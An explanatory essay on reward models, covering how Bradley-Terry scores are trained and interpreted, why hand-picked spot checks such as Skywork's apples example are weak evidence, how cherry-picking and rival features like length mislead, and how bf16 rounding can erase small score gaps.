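# Checking a reward model on hand-picked examples: what such evidence shows and what a proper test requires

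## What a reward model's score is, and how people check it by eye

A reward model is a trained program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models when no simple rule can check a response. A script can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, or run code against its tests, but it cannot distinguish a helpful letter of complaint from a clumsy one. So developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better, train a reward model on those judgements, and then use its scores in place of further judgements.

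*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use a reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores guide the training of a language model, which learns to write responses that score higher. In best-of-N selection, the language model doesn't change. It generates N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to filter training data.

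Anyone who trains or downloads a reward model therefore has reason to test it before using it. The quickest test is a spot check, in which one scores a few hand-picked cases and sees whether the scores match one's intuition. This takes minutes, but its value depends on what the score represents, and so on how the model came to produce it.

### A language model with one output

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns the network's internal state into tens of thousands of numbers, one for each token (a word or word-piece) it might produce next. Riggs explains in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* that developers make a reward model by replacing that layer with one that produces a single number. They keep the rest of the network because scoring text takes some grasp of language, which the network already has. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement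 Learning from Human Feedback*, the new layer usually takes the internal state at the last token of the response, multiplies each component by a weight, and adds up the results.

Those weights start out random, so the score is random too. Training gives the score meaning through preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels may come from people, a known correct answer, or another model. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked people to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

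A reward model can be trained with few human labels, as the Skywork reward models from the company Skywork AI show. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started from two existing chat models, one with 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and one with 27 billion (Gemma-2-27B-it). They replaced the final layer of each with a random one and trained both on about 82,000 preference pairs. They report that human annotators labelled fewer than 14,000 of these. An older reward model, ArmoRM, labelled some 59,500 others by scoring five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became "chosen" and the lowest-scoring became "rejected". Half of those 59,500 pairs were mathematics. Calling a Skywork score a measure of "human preference" therefore slightly overstates the human part, since most of the training labels came from ArmoRM.

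### From a score gap to a probability

The labels only record which response was better. To learn a number from them, developers need a formula that connects scores with choices, and nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A reward model's score s is the logarithm of this strength, so that p = e^s. Put that into the fraction, divide top and bottom by e^s(A), and what remains is

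P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the two scores, the score gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds that A wins by about 2.7.

For each training pair, the network scores both responses, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the chosen response wins. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points, and 3.05 when the rejected response leads by 3. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Because the penalty never quite reaches zero, training still pushes the two scores apart when the model already orders them correctly, though more weakly as the gap grows.

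This recipe is old and simple, and attempts to improve on it have had little success. Liu and colleagues tried seven other penalties on the larger of their two models, and none did better overall. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the successor series, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, on 26 million pairs, still using only the Bradley-Terry penalty.

The percentages are predictions about labels, made on the assumption that the formula describes how labellers choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. People have to use pairs held back from training to measure whether labellers prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1.

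### Why the zero is arbitrary

Suppose two responses to the same prompt score 2 and −1. The gap is 3 and the probability 95%. Now add 100 to both. The scores are 102 and 99, the gap is still 3, and the probability is still 95%. In general

(s(A) + c) − (s(B) + c) = s(A) − s(B)

so the constant c drops out, whatever its size. The training penalty does not change, nor does the ranking of the responses, nor the winner of a best-of-N selection. And because every pair in training shares a prompt, c can be one number for a question about apples and quite another for a request for a poem. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason: for any reward model there is a whole family of others, shifted by a different constant on each prompt, that fit the same data exactly as well.

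It follows that a single score has no meaning alone. To hear that a response scored 4.2 is to learn nothing about it until one knows what some other response to the same prompt scored. A negative score is not a bad mark, either. On the model card (the page that documents a downloadable model) for its Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, NVIDIA prints two scores for the prompt "What is 1+1?". The answer "1+1=2" gets −3.28125 and the answer "1+1=3" gets −4.28125. The right answer lies below zero and nothing has gone wrong. The gap is exactly 1, which the formula would turn into 73%, a modest figure for a sum this easy. (NVIDIA trained this model partly on ratings as well as on pairs, so the conversion is rough.)

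A reward model's scores have no built-in zero, so people who need one have to set it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that responses written by their own labellers averaged 0. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores, which makes no sense if each model has its own offset for each prompt. They added a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

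NVIDIA warns users of its reward model not to compare scores between prompts. The formula doesn't justify such comparisons, and *ResponseRank* (2025) gives a simple example. If the training data compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code, they don't determine how a poem's score should compare with a program's. Comparisons between prompts may still carry some information, because one network computes all the scores from the same internal features, and what it learns about good answers to one question can carry over to another.

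Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how useful raw scores are for comparing responses to different prompts. They pooled the responses to 378 prompts, four to each, kept the 30% with the highest raw scores, and checked their human helpfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Across six reward models, the kept responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which removes each prompt's own level but preserves the ranking within the prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by 0.26 for the 8B Skywork model, so the prompt levels did hold some information about quality.

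The same experiments give good reason not to rely on it. On a second dataset, where average human ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in part of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% of those in the second. A fixed pass mark, such as "above 5 is good", depends on a score level that the training did not set.

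Reward models are one kind of learned scorer, meaning any trained model whose output, a number or a verdict, is meant to reflect quality. A language model used as a judge is another kind, and it needs no new layer. Someone prompts it with a question, two answers and judging instructions, and it writes which answer is better. Translation metrics such as COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) learn to predict the scores that human annotators gave to translations, so those scores fix the metrics' scale, which preference pairs cannot do.

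### Jane's apples

Published spot checks are easy to find. Riggs, for example, made up short answers to simple questions and scored them with a small reward model. Some results were odd. The statement that France's capital is Paris scored higher with "Thank you. No problem!" added to it, and in one case where "I don't know" was the intended reply, an irrelevant sentence about Paris scored higher.

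A simpler example, with a better result, appears on the October 2024 model card of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The developers retrained this version after removing about 5,000 training pairs whose prompts overlapped with those of a benchmark. The card includes a short program that scores two answers to a school arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples. She gives 4 to her friend Mark, buys 1 more, and splits what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. How many does each person get?

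Both answers proceed in three numbered steps, and the first two steps are the same word for word: 12 − 4 = 8, then 8 + 1 = 9. They part at the third. The first answer divides 9 apples among three people and gets 3 each, which is right. The second forgets Jane, divides 9 by 2 to get 4.5, and then announces that each person gets 4. The program's output, which Skywork prints for both sizes of the model, is this:

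| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.6875 | −9.1875 | 22.875 |
| 27B | 0.5625 | −8.5 | 9.0625 |

(The fractions look odd because the program runs the model in a number format that rounds coarsely.)

The two models' scores can't be compared directly because each model's zero point is arbitrary, so the 8B model's higher score for the right answer doesn't show that it rates that answer more highly than the 27B model does. Adding 13.125 to both of the 27B model's scores would raise its score for the right answer to 13.6875, the same as the 8B model's, without changing the gap between its two scores. The table does show that the gap is large and in the right direction for both models. Taken at face value, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the 27B model's gap into about 1 chance in 8,600 that a judge would prefer the wrong answer, and the 8B model's gap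 into about 1 chance in 8.6 billion. But 80,000 preference pairs are too few to distinguish odds of one in a billion from odds of one in a million, so the second figure is best read as meaning only that the scores are very far apart.

Skywork presents the apples example as a demonstration of how to call the software, not as evidence of the model's quality. The program appears under the heading "Demo Code", and its stated purpose is to give "an example of obtaining the reward scores of two conversations". For quality, the model card has a separate table just above, with results from RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. But the example is more vivid than a benchmark average. Someone who runs the program sees both models score a correct answer well above a plausible wrong one, whose error a hurried human marker might have missed. It is natural to wonder whether those four scores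 show that the model recognises good answers.

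## What a few chosen examples can and cannot show

Whether a few good scores show that a reward model recognises good answers depends on what one means by recognising them. People use such scores to support at least five claims, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. The code runs, and a higher score means a better response.
2. The scorer ranks this particular pair correctly.
3. The scorer ranks most pairs correctly in a target population, meaning the prompts and responses that the claim covers.
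4. The scorer does better than a simple rule such as "longer is better".
5. The scorer is safe to optimise against, so that a language model trained to raise its scores ends up writing better responses.

A few pairs with an obvious winner are enough to check that the code runs correctly. For example, the weights of the final layer may fail to load, which makes the scores random. The software may cut off long inputs, so that the end of the response never reaches the network. Someone may also mistake a penalty, where lower is better, for a score. Five easy pairs, at least one of them long, will usually expose such faults. A single pair is not enough, because random scores rank it correctly half the time.

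The claim about a particular pair is even easier to establish. Scoring the pair settles it, provided people agree on which response is better and the gap in scores exceeds numerical error. Both Skywork models rank the apples pair correctly, and further research won't change that because the claim covers only that pair.

A claim about most pairs in a population requires a sample from that population. The tester must define which prompts and responses the claim covers, draw pairs from them at random, and have people who don't know the scores label the better response in each pair. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. It needs a confidence interval to show how much it might vary by chance from sample to sample.

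The choice of population matters a great deal. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a reward model on the Skywork preference pairs and found that it ranked 92.6% of held-back Skywork pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model did the labelling, the same reward model managed 71.7%. On Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, it managed 61.9%. (Noisy labels probably explain part of the drop, since a reward model trained on Helpful-Harmless itself reached only 72.2% there.)

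Showing that a scorer beats a simple rule requires running the rule on the same pairs. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 70% of the population of pairs. A program that always picks the longer response then has a pairwise accuracy of 70%, and a scorer with 72% is only slightly better. The pairs that matter most for this comparison are those in which the better response is shorter, and a hand-picked set may contain none.

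Correctly ranked test pairs, however many, are only indirect evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise against. The pairs usually consist of ordinary responses, but training pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which may include responses unlike any in the test. A direct test requires running the training or best-of-N selection and having something other than the reward model judge the resulting responses.

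### What spot checks are good for

The most basic use of a spot check, and probably the most valuable for the time it takes, is to catch a broken set-up. An accuracy measured with truncated input or a reversed sign is invalid however large the sample, so it makes sense to look at a few cases before measuring it.

Spot checks are also good at refuting claims that something always holds. If a developer says that a scorer always rates a correct answer above an incorrect one, a single failure disproves the claim, provided that nobody disputes which answer is correct, the software runs as its documentation prescribes, and the gap between the scores is too large for rounding to explain. It doesn't matter how many pairs a critic tried before finding the failure. The irrelevant sentence about Paris in Riggs's check is enough by itself to show that the reward model isn't infallible.

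A single failure disproves the claim that a reward model always prefers the better response, but few careful people claim that. It is almost no evidence against the claim that the model usually does. Ten failures don't show how often the model fails unless the critic also says how many pairs were searched to find them, and the same is true of a developer's ten successes.

Examples are also useful after someone has measured a reward model's average accuracy, because the average doesn't show what the errors look like. A model with 90% accuracy may err only on near-ties, or it may fail on every question about medicine. Reading the failures is the quickest way to find out. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, and found that evaluations typically included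 no concrete examples of a model's behaviour and no analysis of its errors. This criticism is compatible with criticising other researchers for presenting examples without metrics.

Examples can also suggest hypotheses. Someone who notices that three polite wrong answers outscored three curt right ones has reason to test whether the reward model favors politeness over correctness. The test needs new pairs, because the three that prompted the hypothesis were bound to agree with it.

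### How many pairs did they try?

A scorer that flips a coin to rank each pair has a (1/2)^5, or about 3%, chance of ranking all five pairs correctly if the pairs were fixed in advance. Five out of five is therefore reasonable evidence against coin-flipping, provided no other pairs were tried.

Now suppose that the person running the check tries twelve pairs and shows the five best. The coin-flip scorer passes whenever it gets at least five of the twelve right. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of twelve right and wrong rankings, 3,302 contain five or more right ones, which comes to 81%. The chance climbs quickly with the number of attempts:

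| Pairs tried | Chance that a coin-flip scorer gets at least five right |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 7 | 23% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | 81% |
| 20 | 99% |

Even an honest developer can end up with examples that favor the scorer. Suppose the developer writes a pair, the scorer gets it wrong, and on reflection the "better" answer looks a little ambiguous, so the developer writes a clearer pair. Each replacement is reasonable, and some of the discarded pairs really were ambiguous. But the developer re-examined only the pairs the scorer got wrong, and after a few rounds of this the surviving examples would make almost any scorer look good.

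In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) consider someone who promotes a new algorithm by choosing which datasets to report. Suppose the algorithm is no improvement, but each dataset has a probability α of showing a success by chance. The probability of at least one success in N datasets is then 1 − (1 − α)^N. With the customary α of 5% and 20 datasets, that is 64%.

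Asking the reporter to show more datasets doesn't help. Komiyama and Maehara prove that when the collection is large, a reporter who may leave out slightly more than half of it can still produce a "significant" improvement where none exists. Asking for more datasets can even make the false claim easier, since a large sample counts as strong evidence in the test. For example, the coin-flip scorer will get about 50 of 100 pairs right. If the reporter shows only those, the score is 50 out of 50, a result that would happen by chance about once in a quadrillion times on pairs fixed in advance.

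An inspector can help by drawing a fresh random sample and comparing its average with the reported one. Komiyama and Maehara tried this on 66 real datasets, using two standard methods, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression. Gradient-boosted trees do better on most of the datasets, but by choosing among them, Komiyama and Maehara could make logistic regression look better. The inspector could detect the bias. The same remedy works for spot checks. If a colleague draws twenty fresh pairs and the scorer ranks only eleven correctly, the 50 successes are no longer strong evidence that the scorer is accurate. A scorer with a true accuracy of 95% would do that badly less than once in a million times. The colleague needs to know which population to draw from, but many spot checks don't specify one.

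Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) give a demonstration with real results in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, which describes a collection of time series (heartbeats, outlines of leaves, readings from household appliances) that many researchers use to test classification methods. They wrote a mock results section for a method named FQT, which made fewer errors than the standard method on all 20 datasets in their table, with reductions of between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points. They then revealed that FQT throws away the first quarter of every time series and applies the standard method to the rest.

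The archive held 85 datasets at the time. Counting a reduction in error rate of at least one point as a win, FQT won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. On one dataset of medical images, its error rate was 23 points higher. The numbers in the mock table were all true, but the table included only the 19 wins and one dataset that had improved by less than a point. As Dau and colleagues point out, an outsider who sees only a subset can't tell whether the researchers chose it fairly or for its results. For some years the archive asked its users to pledge to test on every dataset, but some still tested on a subset.

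Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give reasons to doubt that even a careful auditor could detect the selection afterwards. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a model's decision, as in "with €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Usually many such explanations are true at once, so a lender can leave out the embarrassing ones ("if you had been a man, you would have got the loan"). Hinns and colleagues count an explanation as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the true rule for choosing between them, but an auditor sees only the rule that the provider states.

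In one example using census data, Bob tells Alice, an auditor, that he always reports the explanation that changes the fewest facts about a person. He actually avoids any explanation that changes sex, relationship or marital status. Alice has his code and his list of random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. She checks the first ten cases and finds nothing wrong. When she checks the first hundred, she finds eight in which Bob's stated rule would have picked a different explanation. If 8% of all cases show this mismatch, a random sample of ten will contain none of them 43% of the time.

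Alice cannot detect Bob's selection from the quality of the explanations either. In 100 matched comparisons that varied only the random seeds, the restricted search did better than the unrestricted one 25 times on Bob's own stated measure, so ordinary randomness was enough to hide the effect of the selection. Even when Alice can reproduce every result, she learns only that Bob's procedure could have produced it, and nothing about any runs he may have thrown away.

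The same goes for a published spot check. Anyone can download the scorer and run the program to confirm that the printed scores are genuine, but this doesn't show how many other pairs the developers tried. Unlike Alice, auditors of a scorer don't need to reconstruct the selection, because they can draw new pairs and test the claim directly.

### When a different rule passes the same examples

Even when every result is reported, a feature other than quality can explain a reward model's scores on a few chosen examples. Suppose someone writes five pairs of answers, scores them once and reports all five, and the model scores the good answer higher every time. If each good answer is a full, careful paragraph and each bad one is a single careless sentence, a program that counts words would also get all five right. Length is then a rival explanation for the result.

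A likelihood ratio measures how far a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the result favours neither. If the pairs are independent, their ratios can be multiplied together. The prior odds of the first explanation against the second, multiplied by this product, give the updated odds.

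Suppose one imaginary scorer tracks quality and ranks 90% of pairs correctly, whichever answer is longer. A second flips a coin, so it ranks 50% correctly. A third mostly counts words, so it ranks 90% correctly when the better answer is longer but only 20% when the better answer is shorter. When the better answer is longer, each correct ranking has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the quality scorer against the coin. Against the word counter, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the result doesn't help tell those two apart. When the better answer is shorter, the ratio against the word counter is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

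| Result | Quality against coin flip | Quality against word counter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes, better answer longer | 19 | 1 |
| 100 successes, better answer longer | more than 10^25 | 1 |
| 3 successes, better answer shorter | 5.8 | 91 |

A hundred successes on examples where the better answer is longer leave the word counter exactly as plausible as before, while three successes where the better answer is shorter put the odds at 91 to 1 against it. If the rival is a strict word counter, which never misses when the better answer is longer, each success of the first kind has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/1. Ten of them multiply to 0.35, which is mild evidence that the reward model is counting words.

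These accuracies are invented, but the lesson doesn't depend on them. Adding examples helps rule out a rival only if that rival would have done worse on them. A person who writes all the pairs in one sitting and in one style is likely to build the same confusion into each.

The ratio also shows how much selection weakens the evidence. With five fixed pairs, a scorer that is right 90% of the time gets them all right with probability 59%, against 3% for the coin, which gives the ratio of 19 in the table. If each instead tries twelve pairs and only the best five are shown, the good scorer virtually always has five successes to show, and the coin has them 81% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.2, although the reader sees the same five successes in both cases.

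One real example comes from research on explaining image classifiers, where a saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly drove the classifier's decision. If the classifier answers "bird" and the map traces the bird's outline, the map looks right. But *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that such maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using the classifier at all. Looking at more pictures of birds would not have shown whether a map explained the classifier's decision or only traced outlines.

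Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by scrambling the classifier's internal weights and checking whether the map changed. If it stays the same, it can't be describing how the classifier reaches its decisions. Nauta and colleagues stress that a map can pass this test and still be wrong in other ways.

The equivalent for a learned scorer is to choose pairs on which quality and the rival feature predict different winners, or matched pairs that hold the rival feature constant. The apples pair comes close to being matched, since its two answers share most of their words, but a scorer that gave a low score to any answer containing a decimal would still have passed. No set of examples rules out every rival feature, so it makes sense to start with those a scorer could easily learn.

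### Why people choose agreeable examples

People who check their own ideas tend to pick cases that fit them. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down their own triples, with a reason for each, and learned after each one whether it obeyed the rule. Wason asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident of it.

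In Wason's experiment, students tried to discover a rule by proposing triples of numbers. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted the rule, and the student announced that the rule was to add two each time. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students named it at the first attempt. They had tried 8 triples on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 students who first named a wrong rule. Of those 22, 15 had not tried any triple that conflicted with a reason they had given. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases.

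A spot check has a similar problem. A developer who writes a good answer and a bad one will tend to make the good one good in every way, so that it is accurate, thorough, polite and neatly laid out. A reward model that responds to any one of those features will pass. Like the sequence 8, 10, 12, the pair fits the developer's hypothesis but also fits many others.

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) defends Wason's students. It argues that they used a "positive test strategy", testing cases they expected to have the property of interest. The strategy failed because Wason had designed the task to make it fail. Every triple that goes up by two is also an increasing triple, so testing such triples could never get the answer "no". If the true rule had been "three even numbers", a student who tried 1, 3, 5 would have learned of the mistake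 at once. On this view, it matters most to test the cases most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong, and sometimes those are cases that fit it.

Suppose that a property is fairly rare, and that a hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases but perhaps not the right ones. It then wrongly includes about as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases are in a much smaller group, however, so testing that group is more likely to expose an error. If t is the share of all cases that have the property, the error rate among cases that fit the hypothesis is about (1 − t)/t times the rate among the rest. When t is 10%, testing a case that fits is about nine times as likely to expose an error as testing one that doesn't.

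Suppose a scorer misranks 10% of pairs, and an analyst looking for its weaknesses suspects that these are the 10% in which the wrong answer is longer. If the scorer in fact ranks a third of the suspect pairs correctly, it must misrank about one in 27 of the others. The analyst would need to check about three suspect pairs on average to find a case that contradicts the suspicion, or about 27 of the other pairs. Checking the suspect pairs is therefore more efficient.

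The defence of testing cases where a claim is expected to hold is much weaker when a developer wants to show that a scorer works. The claim "this scorer ranks pairs correctly" describes the common outcome rather than a rare one, and it covers every pair, so the developer can only choose which of those pairs to test. Klayman and Ha's standard favours the pairs on which the scorer seems most likely to fail, and a pair with an obvious winner and an obvious loser is close to the opposite.

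### Examples beside measurements

Published research often relies on such examples. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced methods for explaining machine learning models, published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported their method with anecdotal evidence alone, typically a few explanations that looked reasonable. About 58% evaluated it quantitatively, and 22% ran a study with human users. The share relying only on anecdotes fell over the period.

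It is hard to say whether that share has kept falling. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI in the past decade tested their explanations on people. But a paper can measure an explanation without testing it on people, so this figure isn't an update of the 33%.

Nikulkov's work on reward models combines examples with measurements. An ordinary reward model's scores partway through a response are mostly noise, because its training ignores them. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, added two training penalties meant to make the score after each token forecast the average final score across the ways the response might continue.

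One illustration uses the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" with five answers, "Rome", "It is Rome", "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", "Rome, GA" (a city in the American state of Georgia) and "Rome, also known as The City of Love". "Rome" alone ends with the highest score. In "It is Rome", the score dips over the first two words and jumps at "Rome". The phrase about the Eternal City lowers the score at first, but the score then partly recovers. The two wrong endings, "GA" and the phrase about the City of Love, lower the score.

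These results are intuitive, but they are weak evidence. The example uses one prompt and five very short answers, and a reader can't tell whether other capitals gave less tidy results. "Rome" may also have done well simply because it is short. The illustration is still useful for its intended purpose, showing what a score that changes with each token looks like. It is in an appendix, and the case for the method rests on other tests.

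In one of these, Nikulkov measured how often the reward model picked the better of two responses after reading only the first half of each. On held-out pairs, the largest model trained with the new penalties was right 88.9% of the time, against 60.1% for a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy on complete responses was nearly the same (93.6% against 93.5%). The paper's summary makes the improvement look a little larger by comparing the 88.9% with a baseline of 50%, which is about what several of the smaller ordinary models scored.

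Another test examined the method's central claim, that a part-way score is the best forecast of the final score. If it is, the forecast's error should not be predictable from the forecast itself. Nikulkov found that the errors were positively correlated with the scores, so responses with high part-way scores tended to finish higher relative to their forecasts than responses with low ones did. He therefore says that the intended property holds only approximately. The five answers about Rome could not have revealed this, because an approximate forecast would produce every pattern they show.

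A second example in the paper, similar to the apples problem, is a five-step solution to a simple algebra problem with a mistake in the third step. The score drops sharply at that step. This shows that the method can find a mistake, but not how often it does. ProcessBench, a benchmark of step-by-step solutions, measures this with a score from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't. The method was far from reliable on these harder problems. A version trained on mathematics averaged 44.9, and one trained on the general Skywork pairs averaged 23.7. The best model in the comparison, a much larger one trained on labels for each step, reached 78.3.

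### What to report with an example

Authors can make hand-picked examples much more informative by explaining in a sentence or two how they chose the pairs, how many they tried, and what happened to the rest. For example, they might write, "We wrote twelve pairs before scoring any of them. The scorer ranked nine correctly. We print two of the nine, drawn at random, and all three failures." This result is modest but useful, because the reader knows that the five printed examples came from twelve pairs. If the paper had said only "Here are five examples," they could have come from sixty.

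The reason for choosing particular examples matters because some reasons have nothing to do with the results. Dau and colleagues praise researchers who tested on only 17 of the archive's datasets and explained that they had picked small ones because their algorithm was slow. They are less accepting of researchers who cite a lack of space, since a single scatter plot can show results for any number of datasets. Lack of space is also a weak reason in a model card, which can link to a file containing the full table of pairs and scores.

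The count should also include pairs that the author dropped as ambiguous. An author who wants to remove ambiguous pairs should do so before seeing any scores, or ask someone who hasn't seen the scores to do it.

A provider can instead draw the examples at random from a test set, which takes a few lines of code and removes most of the selection problem. But Hinns and colleagues note that a provider can still run a random procedure with many different seeds and disclose only a favourable one. A scorer that flips a coin has a 3% chance of getting all five right when five pairs are drawn from a large set, but a provider who tries 22 seeds has a slightly better than even chance of finding one that gives five out of five. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that providers declare their seeds in advance.

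Random examples are often dull, so an author may reasonably add a few interesting ones, as long as the author labels them as chosen. If an author doesn't say how the examples were selected, a reader can still take the printed pairs as proof that the reward model ranks those pairs correctly, and can score a few new pairs before believing anything more.

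## Checking that a score gap is larger than numerical error

Scoring a pair shows how a reward model ranks it only if the gap between the two scores is larger than numerical error. A reward model calculates billions of numbers to produce one score, and the computer rounds nearly all of them. The apples gap of 22.875 is far too large to come from rounding, but rounding alone could produce a gap of 0.06.

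### The spacing between neighbouring scores

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent e sets the range the number lies in, from 2^e to 2^(e+1), and the fraction sets its position in that range. The format bf16, a common choice for running language models, has 7 fraction bits, which divide the range into 2^7 = 128 equal steps. The range is 2^e long, so neighbouring values are 2^(e−7) apart. The spacing is 2^(e−10) in fp16, which has 10 fraction bits, and 2^(e−23) in fp32, which has 23.

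A score near 12 lies between 8 and 16, so e is 3:

| Format | Fraction bits | Spacing near 12 |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 0.0625 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.0078 |
| fp32 | 23 | about 0.000001 |

Skywork's demonstration program loads its model in bf16, and all four scores in the apples example are values that bf16 can represent exactly. The 8B model's scores, 13.6875 and −9.1875, are 219 and −147 times 0.0625, the bf16 step size in that range, so the gap between them is 366 steps. The 27B model's −8.5 is −136 times the same step. Its other score, 0.5625, is 144 times 1/256, the smaller step size used for values near it. The next score above 13.6875 that the program could have printed is 13.75, so the scores do not have four-decimal precision even though they are printed with four decimal places.

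Rounding to the nearest step moves a score by at most half a step, so it moves the gap between two scores by at most one step. For the 8B apples gap of 22.875, that is a change of at most 0.0625, which doesn't matter. But if two answers score 12.3125 and 12.25, one step apart, the unrounded gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.125.

The spacing between neighbouring floating-point values doubles at each power of two, so a reward model's zero point, though arbitrary, can affect whether small score gaps survive rounding. In bf16, adding 100 to every score moves scores near 12 into the range from 64 to 128, where neighbouring values are 0.5 apart, and rounding usually erases a gap of 0.0625.

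Coarse spacing also produces ties. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, used bf16 to score 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The candidates had only 32 to 39 distinct scores per problem, and on 12% to 15% of problems the top score was tied, so the winner of a best-of-64 selection depended on the tie-breaking rule. Language models used as judges can produce ties far more often, because many of them give whole-number ratings. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark of scorers for research ideas, such judges often gave identical ratings in more than 40% of comparisons.

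### Why probabilities near 1 hide differences

Some programs turn a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). Scores of 7 and 12 become 0.9991 and 0.999994. But bf16 values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, and the largest one below 1 is 0.99609375, so both probabilities round to exactly 1 and the 5-point gap between the scores is lost. The probability for any other score above about 6.24 also rounds to 1.

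Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied this problem in rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query. A small Qwen3 reranker run entirely in bf16 gave the top five passages for one query a score of exactly 1. When they ran only the last step in fp32, the top five scores were all different, ranging from 0.99914 to 0.99948.

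These ties reversed a comparison between two rerankers. The evaluation software broke ties by the order of the passages in the file, and relevant passages tended to come first. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the Qwen3 model scored 75.0 and a rival scored 74.5. Averaged over all possible ways of breaking the ties, the scores were 68.4 for Qwen3 and 74.2 for the rival. With the last step in fp32, they were 73.4 and 74.3.

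The simplest precaution for a reward model is to keep the raw scores. Anyone who wants a probability can calculate it from the score gap in fp32. Using fp32 here prevents new ties, but it can't restore differences that earlier steps rounded away.

### Why one input can have several scores

Rounding the final score is usually the smallest source of numerical noise. The order in which the computer adds numbers is a larger one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The exact sum is 1.0043, but bf16 values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that spacing, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it starts with 0.0016 + 1, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again.

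Scoring a response with a reward model involves many long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into parts and adds in parallel. How the GPU splits them depends on how many responses it processes together in a batch and how long they are. A response can therefore get one score alone and a slightly different one in a batch of 32, even though the other responses have no bearing on its quality.

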